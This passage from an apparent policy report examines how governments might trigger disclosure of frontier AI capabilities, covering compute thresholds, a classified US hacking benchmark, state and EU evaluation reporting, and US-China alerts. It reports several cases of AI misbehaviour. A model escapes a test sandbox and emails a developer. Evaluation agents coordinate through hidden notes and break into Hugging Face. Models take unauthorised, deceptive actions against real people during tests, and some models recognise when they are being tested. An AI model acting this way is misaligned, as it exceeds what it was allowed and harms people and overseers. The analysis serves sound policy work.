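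For now, the compute threshold probably catches most of the models that matter most in Europe. The strongest models tend to come from companies with a lot of computing power, and Kaplan, who has good reason to play down compute's importance as a legal threshold, still considers it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The case for relying on compute gets weaker each year as efficiency improves, and it was already weak for specialised biological models. Executive Order 14110 gave those models a separate, much lower threshold. The AI Act has no equivalent, and a biological model trained with 10²⁴ operations may not count as general-purpose under the guidelines if it cannot produce language, images or video.

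## A capability benchmark as the trigger: the 2026 US order and company thresholds

In April 2026 Anthropic announced an AI model that it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. Two months later President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which the government tests how well a model can attack computers, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. The order is much closer to an achievement trigger than any compute threshold is, but developers take part voluntarily and the government keeps the threshold secret.

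### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April, it said it would not make it publicly available, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. The company said AI models could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. This means finding mistakes in programs and writing attacks that use them, for instance to break into a computer.

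Defense One (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic asked the model to try to escape from a secure environment. The model got out and emailed one of its developers to tell him.

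Fortune had revealed the model's existence in late March, after a leak. Anthropic told the news site Platformer that it briefed senior US officials on the model's offensive and defensive abilities before the April launch (*Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*). They included officials at CISA, the agency that helps protect American computer networks. Anthropic also briefed the British government. No federal rule required these briefings, so the company chose whom to tell and when.

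Anthropic gave the model first to organisations that could repair their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June, when the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations.

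The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests, and the results support Anthropic on the main point, though some people suspected the company of exaggerating. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model did somewhat better than earlier ones at capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. It did much better at simulated attacks that take many steps.

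In June Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find and concluded that Mythos Preview was well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at writing exploits, and about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear whether Mythos Preview was much better at finding vulnerabilities in practice, because Glasswing's partners were also spending far more on looking for them. Epoch AI also noted the sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet GPT-5.5's launch had caused no catastrophe.

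A government that wanted to use this ability as a trigger would therefore have to choose its test carefully. Some existing benchmarks would have rated GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview equally, but a test of exploit-writing would have separated them. A count of the flaws each model found would have depended partly on its users' budgets.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It sets out a five-step procedure.

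1. Several agencies, led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models.
2. The director of the NSA, the main US agency for electronic spying, decides when a model counts as a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets that standard.
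4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of power grids, banks and the like can use the model to strengthen their defences.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though many news reports describe them as a period before the later public release. If a company planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the government could have access from 1 September, two months before the public.

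The order does not create a duty to declare in the strict sense, because a developer that never contacts the government breaks no rule. It also says that nothing in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Under Executive Order 14110, a company could work out from its own training plan whether it had to report. Under the new order, a company can run its own hacking tests, but the threshold is classified, so it has to show the model to the government to learn whether the model reaches it.

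The benchmark measures only hacking ability, so a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not qualify as a covered model.

### The framework of August 2026

The agencies finished the detailed rules on time. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials presented it to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the next day. They did not publish it, so almost everything outsiders know comes from people who attended or heard about that meeting.

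Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. While the government reviews a model, the framework limits employees' access to it and requires it to stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible rather than early ones.

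The framework leaves out open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. It reportedly says that nothing in it restricts such models once they are released. The exemption is hard to reconcile with the order's purpose, since a review before release matters most for weights that nobody can recall. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, points out that it also excludes the models that worry Washington most, open-weight models from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A voluntary American procedure could hardly have reached those companies anyway.

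The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models.

### Is it a licence in practice?

The government intervened before the framework was in place. On 9 June Anthropic released two successors to Mythos Preview. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that blocked or diverted some requests, and Claude Mythos 5 was for selected organisations. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to both. Anthropic could not easily tell which users were foreign, so it suspended the models for everyone. Forrest mentions news reports that the government and a company using the models had found a way around some of the safeguards.

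Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July the administration approved a broad launch, which followed the next day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by early August Anthropic had worked with the government to strengthen its models' security and had made them available again.

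Critics from both left and right call this licensing. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the steps together amount to a licence, though no single one created it, because every developer has now seen what happened to Anthropic. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank on the right, reached the same conclusion earlier, on the day OpenAI announced its limited launch.

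Just Security, an online law journal, takes the opposite view of the order itself, arguing that the president could not lawfully impose a licence without authority from Congress and that courts would quickly block any attempt to do so. This reading of the order is sound, but it protects companies less than it may seem to. The Commerce Department acted under export control rules, which do not depend on the order, and a court can block a demand only if somebody challenges it. OpenAI, which said it was complying with a request, lost 13 days. A lawsuit would probably have taken longer and damaged its relations with a government that can restrict its next model.

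For a few leading American companies, the review looks compulsory in practice, at least when officials are worried about a particular model. This makes the trigger more effective than the word "voluntary" suggests, but also less predictable, because officials pressured two companies based on their own judgment of the releases, before any framework existed.

### The argument over secrecy

According to Mitchell, defenders of the secrecy justified it in August by citing national security and saying that the document would keep changing as the technology developed.

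The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September for the framework's text, the names of the companies taking part and the legal basis, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On 30 October the government refused to release anything, arguing in a letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and the attached index of documents. The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July.

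The index also lists 28 messages to AI companies that name trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The first is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch and more than a month before the framework was finished. The government therefore seems to have treated at least one model as covered before it had settled the rules.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but sees "no good reason to hide how the program works". His distinction is persuasive because a developer that knew the test tasks could train a model to fail them, whereas it is hard to see what an enemy would gain from knowing which office receives an application or how long a review takes.

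The most practical complaint comes from developers outside the meeting, who cannot tell which models the order covers. A company of 50 people, for example, might find that its new model is unusually good at breaking into networks. It would not have seen the threshold or the framework, and it could not tell whether "state-of-the-art" means the best model in the world or one of the best twenty. Theresa Payton, a White House chief information officer under President George W. Bush, told Mitchell that nobody understands well what will put a model "in the penalty box". The company could ask the government, as the order allows, but asking may invite a delay that it could have avoided by keeping quiet.

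The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert checking for errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the models, because these centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. The agencies would still make the final decision, and the benchmark could stay classified.

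### What the companies promised

AI companies set capability thresholds for themselves before the government did, mainly in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The companies revise these documents often, so the promises they published in the first half of 2025 may have changed since.

| | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 |
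|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for hacking | None yet, only a plan to keep studying the risk | Automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of important vulnerabilities | Significant help with high-impact attacks, among others |
| Who decides that a model has reached a threshold | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Google's own governance bodies |
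| Promise to a government | To notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needs more than the standard protections | No specific promise to notify | To "aim to share information with appropriate government authorities" if the risk is material and unmitigated |

Anthropic made the firmest promise, but even that set no deadline and did not say what the notice should contain. Google DeepMind only stated an aim, and its condition gave the company wide discretion. If the company believes its safeguards work, it can conclude that a dangerous ability poses no unmitigated risk and that it has nothing to share. In all three cases the company judged its own model, and a government that disagreed had no way to start the notification process.

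Anthropic tied its notice to the protections a model needed. This was easier to apply than a rule about ability alone, because a company knows when it has decided to add protections. In May 2025 it gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons such as biological ones. It said it had not determined whether the model had definitely passed the threshold, so if it had promised to report only a definite crossing, it would not have had to give notice at that point.

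Anthropic's 2025 policy had no formal threshold for hacking, the ability that led the company to withhold Mythos Preview a year later. A list of dangerous abilities can go out of date, as the chemical treaty's schedules did when they omitted the Novichok nerve agents. Anthropic briefed officials on the model's hacking ability anyway, so in that case its judgment worked better than its list would have.

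### What a benchmark catches and what it demands

A capability benchmark can identify a dangerous model that a compute threshold would miss, such as a strong Claude model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. It can also exempt a very large model that is poor at hacking. It can detect improvements from post-training, better tools or longer thinking, as long as the testers give the model the tools and time an attacker would have. The benchmark does not have to become stricter each year because training gets more efficient.

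The order also avoids the old problem that achievement triggers lack a date, because the NSA director's decision falls on a particular day. But a government can postpone its own decision, and outsiders cannot tell whether it should have decided earlier.

The timing is the weakest part, because officials asked for models that are nearly ready for release, and a model can do harm while its developer is still testing it. According to Nolan, OpenAI's researchers traced the July break-in at Hugging Face to early May, when software agents evaluating an unreleased model began leaving one another notes in an internal code store. The agents later shared partial exploits there. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions by two OpenAI models between 9 and 13 July. A review in the last 30 days before a launch could easily start too late to prevent an incident like this. The reported limits on employees'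 access would reduce the risk during the review, but not in the months before it.

Even a well-timed benchmark requires a government that can measure hacking ability, which takes far more than checking a company's arithmetic. Officials need access to the model, staff who know how real attacks work, and new tasks whenever the best models solve the old ones. The AI Security Institute has been building progressively harder tests since 2023. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on emerging technology, thinks the United States had prepared less. In a Politico interview quoted by PYMNTS, he called the June interventions "opaque, almost vibes-based" and blamed a failure to hire experts. He is hardly neutral, having served the previous president, but the government did restrict Fable 5 before its agencies were due to finish the benchmark.

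The testing can be dangerous. Nolan reports that during the institute's hacking evaluations in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some of their safeguards, and it has since begun building stricter network controls. A government without the institute's expertise might cause more harm with its tests than it prevented.

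If the test misses an ability, no notice follows, whereas a compute threshold requires one either way.

### Why rivals could hardly share a secret threshold

The United States can use a secret benchmark at home because the NSA both holds the test and makes the decision. An agreement with China would need a threshold that both governments could apply. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union could publish a limit of 150 kilotons without revealing anything about their warheads, because a kiloton means the same thing in both countries. Hacking ability has no such unit, and a score of 60 out of 100 means only that a model solved 60 particular tasks. The United States would have to show China the tasks before China could interpret the score.

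Realistic tasks could reveal which kinds of attack the NSA considers most serious, which defences it expects to fail and perhaps some vulnerabilities it has not told anyone about. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in arms inspections. Two governments could agree on harmless public tasks instead, but developers might then train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would no longer measure how well a model copes with an unfamiliar network.

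Each government could also keep its own secret benchmark and promise to announce any model that passed it. Suppose both set the threshold at 60. The same model might score 65 on the American test and 45 on the Chinese one, because the Chinese tasks were harder or involved different software. The United States would have to announce the model if an American company had built it, but China would not have to if a Chinese company had. Both governments would be keeping their promises, and neither could check whether the other had made its test harder to pass.

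A notice that a model had just passed the benchmark would also show foreign spies which company's weights were most worth stealing. A government that feared theft would have reason to delay the decision until the company had improved its security, which might take months.

Even friendly governments know little about the American threshold. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that after the August meeting it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed as unknown whether the framework prevents companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it does, an ally such as Britain could lose the early access it needs to test American models for itself.

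## Evaluations as the trigger: reporting that a test was done and what it showed

A government can learn what AI models can do by requiring developers to test them and report what they find, without setting a capability threshold. California and the European Union already have rules of this kind, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027.

Rules on evaluations can contain three separate duties: to run an evaluation, to report that it took place, and to report the result. If a company tests a model's hacking ability on 10 October, it fulfils the first duty by running the test and the second by sending a short notice with the date, the model and the subject of the test. Both duties concern an activity, so the company can schedule the test in advance and comply with both regardless of how well the model performs.

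The third duty comes close to declaring a capability, because the report contains evidence of what the model can do. How close depends on the trigger. If the company must report every result within 14 days of a test, the test triggers the duty, and nobody has to judge whether the model has become dangerous. If the company must report only alarming results, somebody has to decide which results are alarming. A government that receives no report then cannot tell whether the model is harmless or somebody found it convenient to judge the results acceptable.

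A duty to test and a duty to report results are each easy to defeat without the other. A company that must report results but need not run tests can keep a worrying ability off the record by not testing for it. If the company must test but need not report the results, it may be the only one that knows what they showed. That duty still has some use, because an official who knows that a test took place can ask about the result.

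### Who reports what in December 2026

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | EU: code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports test results | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Developers of frontier models, if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Companies that signed the code and have a model with systemic risk |
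| To whom | The public for released models, the Office of Emergency Services for internal use | The public and the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office, part of the European Commission |
| At what point | At or before release, and every three months for internal use | Largely as in California | Before the model goes on the EU market |
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |

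The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets large developers mostly decide for themselves what testing they must do. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it will assess "catastrophic risk", but the bill prescribes no particular test. The term covers the risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

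When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. But a company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, so SB 53 also requires a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The company must send this summary to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

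Three months between summaries is a long time in AI development. If a company sends a summary on 1 February 2027 and finds a dangerous ability in a model the next day, the state might not hear of it until 1 May. The company would have to report a serious incident to the same state office within 15 days of discovering it.

The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an analysis of SB 53, records that amendments removed the internal-use assessments from public disclosure and made the summaries of them confidential. The bill expressly lets officials pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the federal government, but that provision does not mention the internal-use summaries, so the information they contain about unreleased models may not reach federal officials.

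Compute still determines which models SB 53 covers. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models fell below the threshold, so the law did not require a release report for them, whatever their tests showed. From January 2027, a state department must review the definitions every year and consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to have to file these reports.

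New York's RAISE Act will add a second regulator but largely the same kind of trigger as California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amended law as aligned with California's. The law firm Davis Polk lists the main duties as filing disclosures, publishing detailed risk management documents and reporting safety incidents. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, much less time than in California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendments cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The Department of Financial Services can write further rules, so the reports may eventually contain more than California's do.

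### The EU's model reports

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code on the most advanced models, separates two kinds of evaluation, so no report is needed on each of the many automated tests that developers run during training. Signatories choose and justify the "trigger points" at which they run quick tests, such as after a certain amount of training compute or when more people gain access to the model. They carry out a full risk assessment at least before placing the model on the market and, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also before a significant update.

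The law firm BCLP explains that signatories must give the AI Office a Model Report before the model goes on the market. The report describes the model's characteristics, how the company assessed its risks and what it did about them, according to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch responsible AI organisation. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts this with California's release reports, which go to the public. A regulator can receive details that would help an attacker if the company published them, but a public report lets independent researchers spot a weak test.

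The code's most unusual requirement is a forecast about models that do not exist yet. Where a company has defined tiers for a risk, it must estimate in its framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and the company must notify the AI Office of the framework. This is probably the nearest thing in current AI rules to advance notice of a capability. Like START I's calculations for untested missiles, the forecast can be made before the model exists, and the company breaks no rule if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

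Reviewing these reports takes staff. The chairs who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies and recommended a safety unit of 100 people. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began.

### Why a failed test proves little

A model's failure at a dangerous task is weak evidence that it cannot do the task. Take a model that can break into a certain kind of network on 1 percent of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails all of the 20 attempts in a test is:

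0.99²⁰ ≈ 82 percent

An attacker who lets the same model try 1,000 times has a better than 99.9 percent chance of at least one success. The company's report of 0 successes in 20 tries would be accurate, but an official would be wrong to conclude from it that the model could not break in.

More attempts reduce this kind of error. After *n* failures and no successes, a tester can be about 95 percent confident that the true success rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 failures, which is expensive when each attempt lasts several hours.

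Repeating a test does not help if every attempt uses the model badly, for instance without tools that a skilled attacker would give it. Developers report in system cards, the documents they publish with new models, that some models increasingly recognise tests. If a report gives only the score, a regulator cannot tell whether the model or the test was weak. To judge a failure, the regulator would also need to know how many attempts the testers made, which tools they provided and how much they spent.

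A test can also become too easy. *wunan's shortform*, a post on LessWrong, quotes a critic who noticed that Anthropic's models had scored close to the maximum on all the company's tests of AI research ability. Such tests cannot distinguish a model that is slightly better than the hardest question requires from one that is far better. The company also had a survey of heavy users, who typically estimated that the model had doubled their productivity, but the critic suspected that they were exaggerating.

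### A trial with 153 novices

A high score on a test may not mean that a model is dangerous in practice. AI models outscore experts on several biology benchmarks, but these mostly test written knowledge, and laboratory work also requires manual skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied how much the models help novices in the laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

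The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, who worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They gave a random group of 77 access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught the participants the techniques. Together, their tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. The assessors did not know which participants had used AI.

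Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, for example, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, but that difference was not statistically significant either. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

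The trial is fairly good evidence that novices with mid-2025 models still found this work very hard, but weaker evidence that the models did not help. The researchers had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few did that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

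A company that had to report this result could truthfully write either "no significant difference" or "about 1.4 times as likely to succeed", and a minister might react very differently to each. Hong and colleagues limited their own choice by registering their main measure before the trial began. A reporting rule could ask developers to do the same.

The delay in getting results is harder to fix. The trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. The models of late 2026 are much stronger, so the trial offers little reassurance about them. Summaries due every three months will mostly have to rely on quicker, less realistic tests.

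### Acting on "cannot rule out"

Developers usually have to decide before they have evidence this good, as Anthropic did in May 2025 when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help someone make a biological weapon.

The point at which extra duties begin affects a company's incentive to test. If they begin only once tests prove a dangerous ability, ambiguous results trigger no duties, so the company gains by testing lightly. If they begin when the company cannot rule the ability out, ambiguous results do trigger them, so a company confident in its model has a reason to test it thoroughly.

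The drawback is false alarms, and Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 may have been one. Hong and colleagues began their trial the month after that decision, and the AI group could use models from the same series. But the trial had little statistical power, and its novices had less experience than some of the people Anthropic was worried about, so it cannot show that the precaution was unnecessary.

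By late 2026 Anthropic was making such judgements about two thresholds. The lower one covers help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and the higher one covers help with novel kinds. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one.

The November judgement is harder to check, because nobody can responsibly run a trial in which volunteers try to invent a new pathogen. It also shows why the trigger matters. If companies must report only threshold crossings, a company that judges its model to be just below the threshold sends no notice, and officials may never see its reasoning. Officials would also see borderline cases if companies had to report every result.

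### METR at Anthropic

An outside evaluator can check a company's judgement if the company gives it access. METR, a California nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's claims about how much AI speeds up AI research. The concern is that models that help build better models could improve faster than anyone can make them safe.

The first review, in May 2026, found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that the report's survey of how people used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk (METR, 2026). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published.

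Anthropic then gave METR much more access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on computing, staffing and benchmark scores. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models for the work. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR still did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

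METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. Its main calculation gave a multiple of 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, but this fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

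These figures are relevant to a threshold that Anthropic had set itself as an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of the August risk report that METR was reviewing. According to the public version, AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

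The margin of error is so wide that the difference between 1.97 and 2 has no scientific meaning, but a rule that required notice at 2 would depend on it. American officials had the same difficulty with Soviet nuclear tests near 150 kilotons. By contrast, nobody disputes that METR's assessment began on 12 August and ended on 29 October. A duty to report the assessment and its findings would have applied whether or not the estimate reached 2.

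Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the results from public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no lasting change of pace, but that the results from unreleased internal models rule this out. A rule that required results only at release would have left a regulator with only the less alarming evidence. Mowshowitz also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks the threshold for dramatic acceleration appears to have been crossed already.

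Readers cannot check most of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full version might not settle the argument.

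Anthropic's reason for withholding details is believable, because details that would convince a sceptic that research has sped up could also help a competitor speed up its own. The same trade-off limits arms inspections. Still, Anthropic decided what the public could read, and it had the most to lose from an unfavourable report. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

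Current laws would give officials uneven access to the same evidence. The European Commission can demand documents about models on the EU market. SB 53 requires a company to state to what extent outside evaluators took part in assessing a released model, but it does not require the company to involve any. California receives only a summary of the assessments of internal use. METR's staff could at least question the people who produced the data, but a rival government that received only a report would also need proof that the tests were genuine.

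## What states could declare to one another about AI

The United States and China have agreed to tell each other about serious AI incidents, but neither has promised to announce a training run, a test result or a new capability. Researchers and AI companies have proposed ways to share more.

### An alert for incidents

President Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Beijing in May 2026 and discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formally set one up. On 20 September, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). Chinese state media mentioned only talks on issues "relating to AI". The proposal did not include export controls on chips, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

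Trump and Xi met in Washington four days later. Afterwards the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents (The News International, *US, China agree on AI ‘communication channel’ after Trump-Xi summit*, 2026) and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Beijing did not immediately comment. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, 2026).

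The American descriptions consistently refer to incidents. In November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report. That would mean sharing methods, and a government could explain how it tests for hacking ability without revealing any model's scores.

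The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but had not gone into a specific definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Two days before that meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The two governments also have not published a definition of a serious incident, so it is unclear whether the United States would have owed China an alert in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Developers in many countries use that platform, but the break-in did not obviously threaten China's national security.

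In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) quote Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who says the US and China need to accept that they share vulnerabilities but do not need to trust each other first. He recommends named contacts, a way to classify incidents and emergency procedures. A communication channel also needs someone to answer it. When US aircraft hit China's embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, Washington failed to get through to officials in Beijing.

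Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, points to another gap, which is that companies have no role. A company will usually learn of an incident first, and California gives it 15 days to tell the state government. If the United States relied on that rule, it could alert China more than two weeks after the company learned of the incident without anyone breaking the law.

### Advance notice of large training runs

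Daley describes an agreement that would give earlier warning. The United States and China would each have to declare any training run above a set amount of computation before it began, and let the other monitor it. The agreement would not limit the size of runs, and Daley does not specify the threshold for declaring them.

National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large computing clusters to keep records that reveal tampering. A technical body run by both countries would receive a narrow selection of these records, compare them with lists of chips, and ask for access if it found a discrepancy. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. Other countries that host chips or cloud services would have to cooperate too.

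Whether the United States and China would want to notify each other depends on whether they expect a lead in AI to last. If both expect to keep developing AI and neither expects a small lead to last, each gains from not being surprised. But if the first country to build a sufficiently advanced model could gain a lasting advantage, the leader would weaken its position by giving notice. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, which suggests that Washington may think it has a lead to lose.

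In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, published a much stricter draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute wants governments to prevent superintelligence until somebody can build it safely. Its draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and require notice before any run between 10²² and 10²⁴. A separate limit of 10²³ would apply to post-training.

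The draft would also require monitoring of clusters equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 18 days to reach 10²² operations, the level that requires notice, and about five years to reach 10²⁴, the banned level. A cluster too small to be monitored could therefore reach the notice level but could hardly reach the banned one.

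Both proposals use training compute as an activity trigger, but for different purposes. Daley's notices are meant to reduce surprise while development continues, so a missed training run would matter mainly if the model turned out to be important. The institute's draft uses notices to help enforce a ban, so its threshold has to be low enough to leave a margin for more efficient training.

### A limit based on loss

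In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress by pre-training loss, the measure of a model's prediction errors, instead of compute. For a text of *N* tokens, the loss is:

loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ), with *n* = *N*

Here *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token that actually came next, *p*₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. If a model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 50, 25 and 80 percent, their losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the average is 0.77. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100 percent would have a loss of zero.

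Researchers often quote *perplexity*, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss (also called "log-perplexity"). A loss of 0.77 gives a perplexity of about 2.15, the same uncertainty as choosing between slightly more than two equally likely tokens.

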